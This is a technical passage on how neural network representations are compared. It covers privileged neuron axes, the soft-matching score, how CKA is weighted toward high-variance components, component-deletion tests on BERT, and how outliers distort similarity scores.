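A transformer carries information from layer to layer in the residual stream, a vector of activations for each word or word fragment. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting value, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The values at the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons.

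The ReLU argument applies directly to MLP neurons, even though many transformers use a smoother function than the ReLU. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the nonlinearity makes the neurons' basis privileged by construction. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. If we rotated it and put the inverse rotation into the matrices that read from it, the model would compute almost the same outputs.

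There are still reasons to expect features to align somewhat with the residual stream's axes. A few of the model's operations act on the stream one coordinate at a time. Most developers also train with the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately, so training can depend on the axes even where the model's outputs do not.

### The soft-matching score

To find out whether two networks share their axes, we need a measure that changes when we rotate the activations but not when we renumber the neurons. The Procrustes distance restricted to renumbering, which was 2.16 for Networks A and B, meets this requirement. But it pairs neurons one to one, so both networks must have the same width.

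Khosla and Williams remove this restriction with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to receivers at the lowest total cost. Each of the N_x neurons in the first network supplies 1/N_x units, and each of the N_y neurons in the second receives 1/N_y units. The plan P states how much goes from neuron i to neuron j, and the cost per unit is the squared distance between their tuning curves. The soft-matching distance is

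d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ P_ij ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

where xᵢ is column i of X and yⱼ is column j of Y. If we first center every tuning curve and scale it to length 1, the dot product xᵢᵀyⱼ is the correlation between two neurons, and the same plan that minimizes the distance also maximizes the soft-matching score:

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ P_ij xᵢᵀyⱼ

When the networks have the same number of neurons, the best plan pairs the neurons one to one, and the score is the average correlation between paired neurons. The score is 1 for Network A and a copy with its neurons swapped. It is 0.71 for Networks A and B, because the best pairing matches Network A's colour neuron with neuron 2 of Network B and its shape neuron with neuron 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.71.

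When two networks have different numbers of neurons, a neuron's supply can be split among several partners. The colour-only network has one neuron, which must receive half its supply from Network A's colour neuron and half from the shape neuron, so the score is 0.5. A simpler method would match each neuron to its most similar partner in the other network and average the correlations. The colour-only network and a shape-only network would then both match Network A perfectly, despite having nothing in common with each other. Khosla and Williams give a similar example with six tuning curves and point out that the simpler method makes wide layers look similar to everything.

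A high soft-matching score still doesn't show what any neuron carries. Network B scores 1 against an exact copy of itself, yet neither of its neurons is a colour neuron. The plan P is more informative than the score, because someone who already knows the colour neuron in one network can use P to find its counterpart in another. Researchers can also separate features out from the neurons first and then apply soft matching to those features, which matters when a network has more features than neurons.

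### Do separately trained networks share their axes?

Khosla and Williams begin with the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The layer has 64 filters, each a pattern of weights over a small patch of the image, and many of them visibly detect edges. After a random rotation that mixes the 64 filters, almost none of them do. Rotating the filters also rotates the layer's activations before the nonlinearity, so the two versions are identical under CKA.

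Weights in deeper layers are hard to interpret by eye, so Khosla and Williams used the soft-matching score there. They drew a random rotation Q and measured s(XQ^α, Y) as α increased. The activations keep their original axes at α = 0, rotate partway at values in between, and are fully rotated at α = 1. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not change the score.

Khosla and Williams compared early and late layers of image classifiers in three settings: two ResNet20 networks trained from different random starting points, a ResNet20 and a network with a different architecture (VGG16), and networks trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each setting, the score was highest with the original axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased. The networks' axes therefore agree more than expected by chance, even across architectures. They are still far from identical,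 and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden neurons have no meaning that people can recognize, so the tuning curves these networks share need not correspond to features we can name.

Brains may have shared axes too. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for them in several kinds of recordings from different brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. They also report that these axes have benefits, including fewer active neurons, less wiring and better generalization under biologically realistic constraints. This is a conference abstract and gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence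 that shared axes exist than of how strong they are.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular axes improve performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective that either raised or lowered the soft-matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away from it (p < 10⁻⁴), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

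They interpret this as evidence that privileged axes help networks with nonlinearities. But the soft-matching score can drop when a network's geometry is distorted as well as when its axes are rotated, and the distortion alone could reduce accuracy. A cleaner test would hold the Gram matrix fixed and change only the axes.

A theoretical result is consistent with these experiments. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, and an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) aligns their representations, then their privileged axes must also align. In that idealized case, agreement in geometry would imply agreement between neurons. A researcher would still have to look at the neurons to learn which one carries colour, and trained networks need not be minimal solutions.

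### Does a rotation-sensitive measure compare models better?

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers (two convolutional networks, a transformer and a hybrid) with human brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used 1,000 images that four participants had each seen three times. The scans covered three streams of visual processing, including the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognizing objects.

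Linear regression from model to brain gave similar scores across models and streams. With the soft-matching score, convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than transformers did, and all the models matched that stream better than the other two. Khosla and Williams consider these results more plausible, but agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a measure is correct. The brain data also came from voxels, each of which pools the activity of many neurons, so the comparison doesn't show that single neurons in the brain match single units in a model.

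Linear regression is more flexible than RSA or CKA, and comparing soft matching directly with those two gives a different impression. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well similarity measures distinguish families of vision models, using 35 models grouped by architecture and training method. They computed d′, the difference between average similarity within families and across families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA (3.95) and linear CKA (3.91) separated the families better than soft matching (3.59).

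So a researcher who wants to sort models into families loses nothing by using CKA, at least on this test. Sensitivity to the neuron basis matters for questions about neurons, but it doesn't necessarily make a measure better for other tasks.

### How much do the axes matter in language models?

De Varda and colleagues ran a rotation experiment on the residual streams of 12 language models, where the architecture gives much less reason to expect privileged axes. For each unit in a target system, they used one set of inputs to find the language model axis most correlated with it, then measured that pair's correlation on new inputs. They repeated this after rotating the model's activations. The targets were other language models, brain scans of people reading, and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

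The original axes did slightly better than random ones. When the targets were other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. For the brain scans, rotation reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, again with a drop for all 12 models. For the five groups of linguistic features, the average advantage of the original axes ranged from 0.018 to 0.054.

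De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to match each target as well as possible, and tested it on held-out data. It matched better than the original axes for every model and every target, by a wide margin except on the brain scans. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks together did about as well as a separate one for each task. The researchers therefore call the original axes "partially canonical". So for someone looking for a feature in the residual stream, single units carry more information than random directions, but other directions carry much more.

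Most of the preference seems to come from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models (a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints) that started from different random seeds. Averaged over five model sizes, the advantage of the original axes was 0.003 before training (not statistically significant) and 0.014 after training.

They suggest that Adam may be responsible, because it could lead a coordinate of the residual stream to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so inherit their tuning. They have not tested this explanation. They also report that the original axes of vision networks and sensory brain areas come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

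### A nonlinearity does not guarantee specialized neurons

The kind of nonlinearity also matters. Like a ReLU, tanh acts on each neuron separately, but it treats positive and negative values symmetrically, squeezing large ones towards 1 and −1. If we apply tanh to our example instead, every activation in Network A shrinks by a factor of 0.76 and every activation in Network B by a factor of 0.63. All four inputs remain distinct in both networks, and the CKA is still 1. For these inputs, tanh gives no reason to prefer Network A's axes.

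In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found a related contrast in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used tanh activations and others used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

Saha and colleagues looked for two separate parts of each network's activity, one for each of two unrelated tasks, such that removing either part impaired only its own task. They scored the separation with an index on which 0 means no selective effect. When the parts had to consist of whole neurons, the index was 0.59 for softplus networks and 0.00 for tanh networks. When they could rotate the activations first, it was 0.73 for softplus and 0.37 for tanh.

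The tanh networks therefore kept the two tasks partly separate, but along directions that mixed many neurons. A researcher who removed neurons one group at a time would have missed this separation. Even when a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, we cannot assume that each function has its own neurons.

### Reorganizing the neurons without changing the score

In the rotation experiments, researchers changed the axes after training. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, instead trained networks to organize their neurons differently, then checked whether RSA and CKA detected the change. The networks had two convolutional layers and an output layer, and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers analyzed the 800 neurons that feed the output layer.

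Some networks trained only to classify digits. For the others, Bertram and colleagues added a loss that clustered the neurons by preferred digit, meaning the digit that produced a neuron's highest average activation. Let zᵢ be the activations of neuron i over a batch of images, scaled to length 1. For each neuron i and each partner p with the same preferred digit, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) ]

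averaged over partners and neurons, with the constant τ set to 0.07. The loss falls when neurons that prefer the same digit have similar tuning curves and neurons that prefer different digits do not. A factor λ sets its weight relative to the classification loss. The main comparison was between λ = 10 and λ = 0, with 20 random seeds for each.

To measure how the neurons were organized, Bertram and colleagues treated each neuron as a point, placed according to its responses to the inputs. Neurons with similar responses lie close together, so those that specialize in the same digit form a cluster. The researchers compared these sets of points using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the soft pairing of points that best preserves the distances within each set, and converted the result to a similarity with a maximum of 1. Unlike RSA, which compares distances between inputs, this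 measure compares distances between neurons.

The table shows the average similarity to the baseline networks, along with some measures of how the networks worked.

| Measure | Baseline (λ = 0) | Clustered (λ = 10) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | no |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | no |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 | no |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 | yes |
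| Attribution entropy, 800 neurons | 5.919 | 5.756 | yes |
| Attribution overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 | yes |
| Average accuracy on strongly blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 | yes |

The clustering loss substantially changed how the neurons were organized, but neither RSA nor CKA detected the change. Procrustes R² didn't either, as expected, since it is also rotation-invariant. So this result is no reason to replace CKA with Procrustes.

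The attribution measures estimate how much each neuron contributes to the score for each digit by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that score. Lower entropy means the contributions are concentrated in fewer neurons. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 372 neurons to an even spread over about 316. Lower overlap means different digits rely on more separate sets of neurons. In the second convolutional layer, channels with similar weights also shared a preferred digit more often, with an assortativity (a correlation between linked channels) of 0.501 instead of 0.277.

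The effect on behaviour was modest. The difference in accuracy on blurred images was significant only when averaged over the strongest blur levels. When Bertram and colleagues tested each level separately, none of the five showed a significant difference. The two groups also differed slightly on unblurred images, where the clustered networks were 98.3% accurate and the others 98.6%.

RSA and CKA also fall when the clustering loss is strong enough. In a separate series of runs, RSA with the baseline fell from 0.997 at λ = 0.1 to 0.968 at λ = 10 and 0.897 at λ = 50, and CKA fell to 0.936. At λ = 10, the reorganization changed the geometry slightly, but no more than the usual variation between networks with different seeds.

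Bertram and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. They compared the full population with two samples of about 100 neurons each, one spread across the whole range of tuning and the other concentrated in ten tight clusters. For the retina, CKA was 0.97 for the spread-out sample and 0.98 for the clustered one. In a model trained to predict mouse brain activity, however, the clustered sample scored lower, with an RSA of 0.75 compared with 0.88 for the spread-out sample.

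This is a workshop paper, and its only experiment with controlled training uses a small network and an easy dataset. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering loss changes both how sharply neurons are tuned and how they connect, so it is unclear which change produced the differences in attribution and blur robustness. They did not test the soft-matching score. The experiment shows that a training objective can reorganize a layer's neurons without changing the layer's CKA with ordinary networks. It is one of several cases in which networks that work differently receive a high similarity score.

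The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can miss differences in neuron tuning because it compares distances within each network, not whether paired neurons respond to the same inputs. The two tuning curves are √8 apart in both Network A and Network B, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance computed directly from these curves is zero, even though only one network has a colour neuron. The soft-matching score of 0.71 reflects this difference because it is based on comparing the tuning curves themselves.

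## Why do a few high-variance components decide the score?

Two networks can have clearly different Gram matrices and still receive a CKA close to 1 if they differ only along directions in which the activations vary little. CKA compares every principal component of one network with every component of the other and weights each pair by the product of their variances. One or two large components can therefore determine the score, whatever features the smaller ones carry. The small components can be recovered from the Gram matrix K, unlike the neuron axes, but they hardly affect CKA.

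### CKA as a sum over pairs of components

Projecting the n inputs onto a principal component gives n numbers, a pattern over the inputs. Let uᵢ be this pattern for component i of the first network, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of its squares before scaling. For centered activations, λᵢ is n − 1 times the variance along the component. The uᵢ are the eigenvectors of K and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. With vⱼ and μⱼ for the second network, the two Gram matrices are

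K = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ  and  L = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of K and L:

tr(KL) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ tr(uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²

If we replace L with K, only the terms with i = j remain, because the patterns of different components are perpendicular. The squared norm of K is therefore Σλᵢ², and we arrive at the form that Kornblith and colleagues give:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢλᵢ²) · √(Σⱼμⱼ²) )

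The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the patterns of two components. It is 1 if the components order and space the inputs the same way, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes linear CKA as a similarity between all pairs of principal components, weighted by the variance they explain.

For Network A and the colour-only network, every eigenvalue is 4 and only the colour patterns match, so the formula gives 16/(√32 · 4), or 0.71, as before.

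When two networks share a component with the same variance λ, that component adds λ² to the numerator. Variance grows with the square of activation size, so a component whose activations are 10 times as large has 100 times the variance and 10,000 times the weight.

High-variance components dominate RSA with squared Euclidean distances for a similar reason. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum over components, and each term is proportional to that component's λ, so a component with little variance barely changes any distance.

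### Deleting fifty components

Suppose one component of a layer has variance 100 and fifty others have variance 1 each. If we delete the fifty small ones, we remove a third of the variance and all but one of the directions that the activations occupy. The CKA between the original and what remains is

100 · 100 / ( √(100² + 50 · 1²) · 100 ) = √(10000/10050) ≈ 0.998

If the same third of the variance were in a single component of variance 50, deleting it would lower the score further, to √(10000/12500), or about 0.89. CKA is therefore least sensitive to information spread thinly over many components. If we instead delete the large component and keep the fifty small ones, CKA falls to 0.07.

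The Procrustes distance responds more to small components than CKA does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that when two representations have the same patterns and differ only in their variances, λᵢ and μᵢ, the squared distance is Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)². In our example this is 50, the variance we deleted. For a fairer comparison with CKA, we can turn the Procrustes distance into a cosine, ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F), which is 100/√(150 · 100), or about 0.82. As an angle, the change is about 4 degrees for CKA and 35 degrees for Procrustes.

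Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) goes to the other extreme. In the version that averages squared correlations, it uses the same sum as CKA but drops λ and μ, so every component counts equally. Suppose two networks each have one component of variance 100 and fifty of variance 1, and the patterns they don't share are uncorrelated:

| What the two networks share | CKA | Procrustes cosine | CCA |
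|---|---|---|---|
| only the large component | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| only the fifty small components | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The measures differ in how much weight they give to differences in low-variance components. How much weight those differences should get depends on what networks use the components for.

### The component-deletion test

Ding and colleagues tested this in 2021 on BERT, an early Transformer language model. They deleted principal components from a layer's activations, starting with those of lowest variance, and checked how much information about sentiment was left. They measured this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a sentence is positive or negative. With the last layer intact, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

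For each measure, the detection threshold was the average distance between BERT models that differed only in their random seed. A deletion counted as detectable once the reduced layer was further than this from the original.

Besides CKA and Procrustes, they tested projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to canonical correlations that account for more of one network's activations.

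| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation with accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.751 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.860 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.870 |

The layer has 768 neurons, and CKA did not change detectably until only about 23 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

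These thresholds depend partly on how far apart each measure places the models with different seeds. The test in the last column doesn't use this cutoff. Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of a layer from each of ten BERT models by deleting between 0 and 767 components. They took the version with the highest probe accuracy as a reference, correlated each version's distance from it with the difference in accuracy, and averaged the result over the last five layers. CKA again came last, although its correlation of 0.751 is still fairly strong. Both tests use a single probing task, and other features may depend on other components.

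### High scores without the task information

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) built up a representation instead of deleting components from a finished one. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the synthetic data.

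In one of the five sets of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. Even as CKA between the synthetic data and the recordings approached 1, a decoder identified the relevant feature less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. The same happened when similarity was measured by linear regression without regularization or cross-validation.

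To see why, Cloos and colleagues used a simpler target with two components, one for the monkey's choice and one for the strength of the motion. When the two had about the same variance, both appeared in the synthetic data together. When the variances differed, optimizing CKA produced the larger component first and the smaller one only at very high scores. The eigenvalue formula predicts this. With variances of 10 and 1, data that reproduce only the larger component already have a CKA of 10/√101, or 0.995. Optimizing the angular version of the Procrustes distance produced the smaller component much earlier.

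In a further experiment on one dataset, they optimized two measures together to find which combinations of scores were possible. A high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but not vice versa. They also found no score that was good enough for every set of recordings. An angular Procrustes similarity above 0.5 might be good for one set, while another required more than 0.8.

### Networks give some features more variance than others

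Weighting components by variance would do little harm if a feature's variance reflected how much the network relies on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training networks to compute several features that mattered equally to the output (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*).

In the simplest experiment, a small network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. One output gave the value of a single input, which is an easy, linear feature. The other gave whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is harder because no weighted sum of the inputs gives the answer. The network learned both features perfectly and generalized to new inputs. In the last hidden layer, both features served the same function, since each determined one output.

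The researchers then measured how much of this layer's variance each feature explained by regressing the activations on the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%.

Part of the difference in variance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and its variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

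The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, and a regression from the final answer does not capture all of them. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its inputs.

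Besides complexity, a feature's frequency in the training data and its position in the output sequence also affect its variance. Features present in 10% of the training examples had less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In Transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally had more variance at the last layer before the output.

Most of these biases favour simple features, but there are exceptions. For images of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let activations skip layers). ResNets, which have these connections, favoured shape, although they also learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, ended with a slight bias towards the hard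 feature. So we can't correct a similarity score just by assuming that complex features always account for little variance.

A feature with little variance can still control the output. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average activations for inputs without the hard feature from the average for inputs with it, which gives a direction in activation space. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this vector reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every test input and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged, except when the multiple was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations than reversing answers about the easy one. To find the direction, the researchers needed the activations and the feature's value for each input, not just a comparison with another network.

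Looking at the largest components would not have revealed the hard feature. The network had perfect accuracy on the easy feature when the researchers kept only the top two components, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four.

### The effect on RSA

Suppose a network represents the easy feature in a component with 50% of the variance and the hard feature in one with 5%, and the rest of the variance is spread too thinly to affect the score. The CKA between this network and one that represents only the easy feature is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.05²), or about 0.995. The CKA between it and a network that represents only the hard feature is 0.10.

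Hermann and Lampinen (2020) observed this pattern in *What shapes feature representations?* when they used RSA to compare a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on a single label. The network that computed both features closely resembled the one that relied on the easy feature. A researcher might conclude from the score alone that the two networks did the same thing.

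The 2024 experiments extended the comparison to networks trained on various pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only linear features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distances in RSA gave similar results and did not remove the bias.

A property that contributes little variance is also harder to detect when testing whether a brain or network represents it. In RSA, a researcher usually builds a model dissimilarity matrix for the property (for example, with small distances between two animals and large ones between an animal and a tool) and correlates it with the measured matrix. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) simulated this test with known properties and added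 noise. RSA had low statistical power for properties that contributed little variance, because the measured matrix mostly reflected the other properties.

The proposed alternative to RSA first splits the similarity matrix into a few non-negative patterns over the inputs, then tests each property against the pattern that matches it best. It detected the true properties at higher noise levels than RSA did. The advantage was larger when the simulated properties came from human similarity judgments and differed in how much variance they contributed. The similarity matrix therefore contained the low-variance information, but correlating whole matrices obscured it.

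Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how a system's representations can differ from the computation it performs. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the value the ordinary calculation would have had at that point. The features the system uses need not be readable by a linear decoder, so a feature could be essential to the computation and still explain almost no variance in a linear regression. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which might help explain why brains and trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

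### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues defend the emphasis on large components because these are the ones that networks trained from different random starting points share. Distances between activations, which depend mostly on these components, have also been useful in practice. Perceptual loss, for example, uses these distances to measure how similar two images look.

Many low-variance components, by contrast, may be noise. The network with one easy and one hard feature has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect them. *Representation biases* therefore warns that a measure that ignored variance would replace one bias with another.

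Ding and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that differed in random seed, a change that should matter little. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes was in between and could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

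They then correlated the distances with differences in probe accuracy, as in the deletion test, but used all 12 layers of ten models. This time CKA had the highest rank correlation of the three measures, at 0.905 for the sentiment probe, compared with 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for PWCCA. The order was the same for a second probe, which matched questions with sentences that answer them (0.876, 0.862 and 0.763).

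PWCCA still gives some weight to variance, and Ding and colleagues report that the unweighted versions of CCA did far worse. They suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to unimportant components, while the layers of a single network pass these components on largely intact. A measure that gives unimportant components too much weight would therefore score two layers of one network as more similar than the same layer in two networks. This would also help explain why CCA did so badly at matching layers across networks in tests by Kornblith and colleagues.

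In the same researchers' comparison on unfamiliar data, the ranking of the measures depended on the benchmark. Procrustes was close to the best measure in both the deletion and layer tests, so it is a reasonable compromise.

However, a component that recurs across training runs isn't necessarily important. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to report either shape or texture, then used RSA to measure the similarity between pairs of networks trained on the same task. The average was 0.624 for shape and 0.408 for texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks scored 0.619. Easy features can thus be both larger and more consistent than hard ones, even when the networks need both equally.

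Nor is a large component necessarily meaningful. A single extreme input can create one, and so can random activity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong noise to one of them, in directions that the original activity does not use. With enough noisy directions, the Gram matrix of that network approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are equal. The eigenvalue formula then gives

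CKA ≈ Σᵢλᵢ / ( √n · √(Σᵢλᵢ²) ) ≤ √(k/n)

where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation. With two dimensions and 200 inputs, the score cannot be much above 0.1, although the original information is still there and a decoder could ignore the noisy directions.

Irrelevant variation can have the opposite effect if both systems share it. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes a simulation in which some of the correlated activity between two systems was related to a task and some was not. The RSA score quickly levelled off as the unrelated correlation overshadowed the task-related one.

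Kornblith and colleagues show that canonical ridge, a regularized form of CCA, interpolates between CCA, linear regression and linear CKA, and they leave open whether another weighting would suit particular problems better. But any weighting based on variance alone will give a small component that the network uses the same weight as an equally small component that is noise. An intervention like the one on the hard feature can distinguish them if the researcher already has a candidate direction to test. Lampinen and colleagues caution that researchers usually find these candidates with regression, clustering or principal component analysis, which are also more likely to pick out features with high variance.

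## How much can one outlier, one shifted class or a small sample change the score?

A single extreme input, or a group of inputs far from the rest, can produce a high-variance component. Such components dominate CKA, so a few inputs can determine the score. A small sample also distorts the score by making unrelated networks look alike.

### Moving some of the inputs far away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a centered representation X with an altered copy of itself. In the copy, a subset S of the inputs stays in place and all the other inputs move a distance c in the same direction. Their Theorem 1 gives the linear CKA between X and the copy as c grows without limit:

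lim CKA = ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖x̄_S‖² / mean‖x‖² · √PR

The first factor depends only on ρ, the fraction of inputs in S. It is 1 when S contains half the inputs and close to 0 when S is small.

The second factor is the squared length of x̄_S, the average activation vector of S, divided by the average squared length over all inputs. X is centered, so this factor measures how far S already was from the overall average. It is 1 if S is a single input at a typical distance from that average.

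PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use, and equals k when the activations have k components of equal variance. A layer with one component of variance 100 and fifty of variance 1 has a PR of only 2.2, although its activations occupy 51 dimensions.

Corollary 3 applies the theorem to a single outlier. Moving all the other inputs one way is equivalent to moving the outlier the opposite way, because centering removes any shift that all inputs share. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier that started at a typical distance and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is

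(1/9,999) · 1 · √25 ≈ 0.0005

The other 9,999 inputs have exactly the same arrangement in both representations, yet the score is almost zero.

The eigenvalue form of CKA explains why. Let z be the pattern over inputs that equals ρ for the inputs that move and −(1 − ρ) for those that stay. When c is large, the shift is so much bigger than everything else that the copy's centered Gram matrix is nearly c²zzᵀ, which has only one component. The CKA with X is then

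zᵀKz / (‖z‖² · ‖K‖_F)

and c cancels. The quantity zᵀKz/‖z‖² works out to n · ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖x̄_S‖², and ‖K‖_F is n · mean‖x‖²/√PR. Dividing one by the other gives the theorem. The direction of the shift has no effect on the limit. The arrangement of the inputs in X still matters, because the average squared length and the participation ratio depend on it.

In Network A, for example, the score approaches (1/3) · 1 · √2, or about 0.47, as the red circle moves infinitely far away. This limit is much higher than before because the red circle is one of only four inputs.

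The limit should be small in practice when the subset is chosen at random, because the subset's average is then close to the overall average. The expected limit is √PR/(n − 1) for a random subset of any size, which in our example is again 0.0005. Davari and colleagues argue that the limit will be small partly because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That reason isn't convincing, because shrinking all the activations leaves the second factor unchanged.

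### How far do they have to move?

The theorem describes an infinite shift, so it does not tell us whether a realistic outlier matters. We can work this out for a shift along a direction that the original activations do not use. The copy's Gram matrix is then exactly K + c²zzᵀ, and for a random subset of a large sample

CKA ≈ 1/√(1 + t²), where t = ρ(1 − ρ) · √PR · c²

Here c is in units of the typical length, the square root of mean‖x‖². The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 25. The last column gives the limit for RSA with Spearman's correlation, again for a random subset.

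| Inputs moved | Shift that lowers CKA to 0.71 | Shift that lowers CKA to 0.1 | Limit of Spearman RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 141 | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.50 |

A lone outlier in a large sample therefore has to be very extreme to change the score much. An outlier at ten times the typical length lowers CKA only to 0.999 in a sample of 10,000 inputs, but to about 0.25 in a sample of 100. A group of inputs can lower CKA as much with a much smaller shift, because every input in the group contributes to the new component.

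Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to an outlier because it uses only the order of the distances. However far the outlier moves, only the pairs that include it change rank, and they make up 0.02% of all pairs. The Procrustes distance, which Davari and colleagues recommend using alongside CKA, is also less sensitive. When a single outlier lowers CKA to 0.1, the cosine version of Procrustes is still 0.58.

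### Two cubes and a shifted class

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second cube just beside it. They moved the second cube in a random direction without changing the arrangement of the points inside either cube. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2. This agrees with the theorem, which gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes.

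CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel also fell below 0.2 when the width σ was equal to the median distance between points or half of it. It did not change when σ was 0.2 times the median, but this stability probably comes from the narrow kernel rather than from robustness. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points in the original cubes are about the median distance apart, so the kernel gives them a similarity of about exp(−12.5), or 0.000004. Each point is then similar only to itself, and the Gram matrix is almost an identity matrix. Any two representations with such matrices have a CKA near 1, even if they are unrelated. Davari and colleagues warn that such a narrow kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

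Their Corollary 4 concerns classification. Suppose a linear classifier separates the inputs in S from the rest by checking whether w·x is greater than a threshold k. If the rest move along a direction v perpendicular to w, then

w·(x + cv) = w·x + c(w·v) = w·x

So the same classifier still works, and every input is as far from the decision boundary as before, but CKA falls as the theorem predicts.

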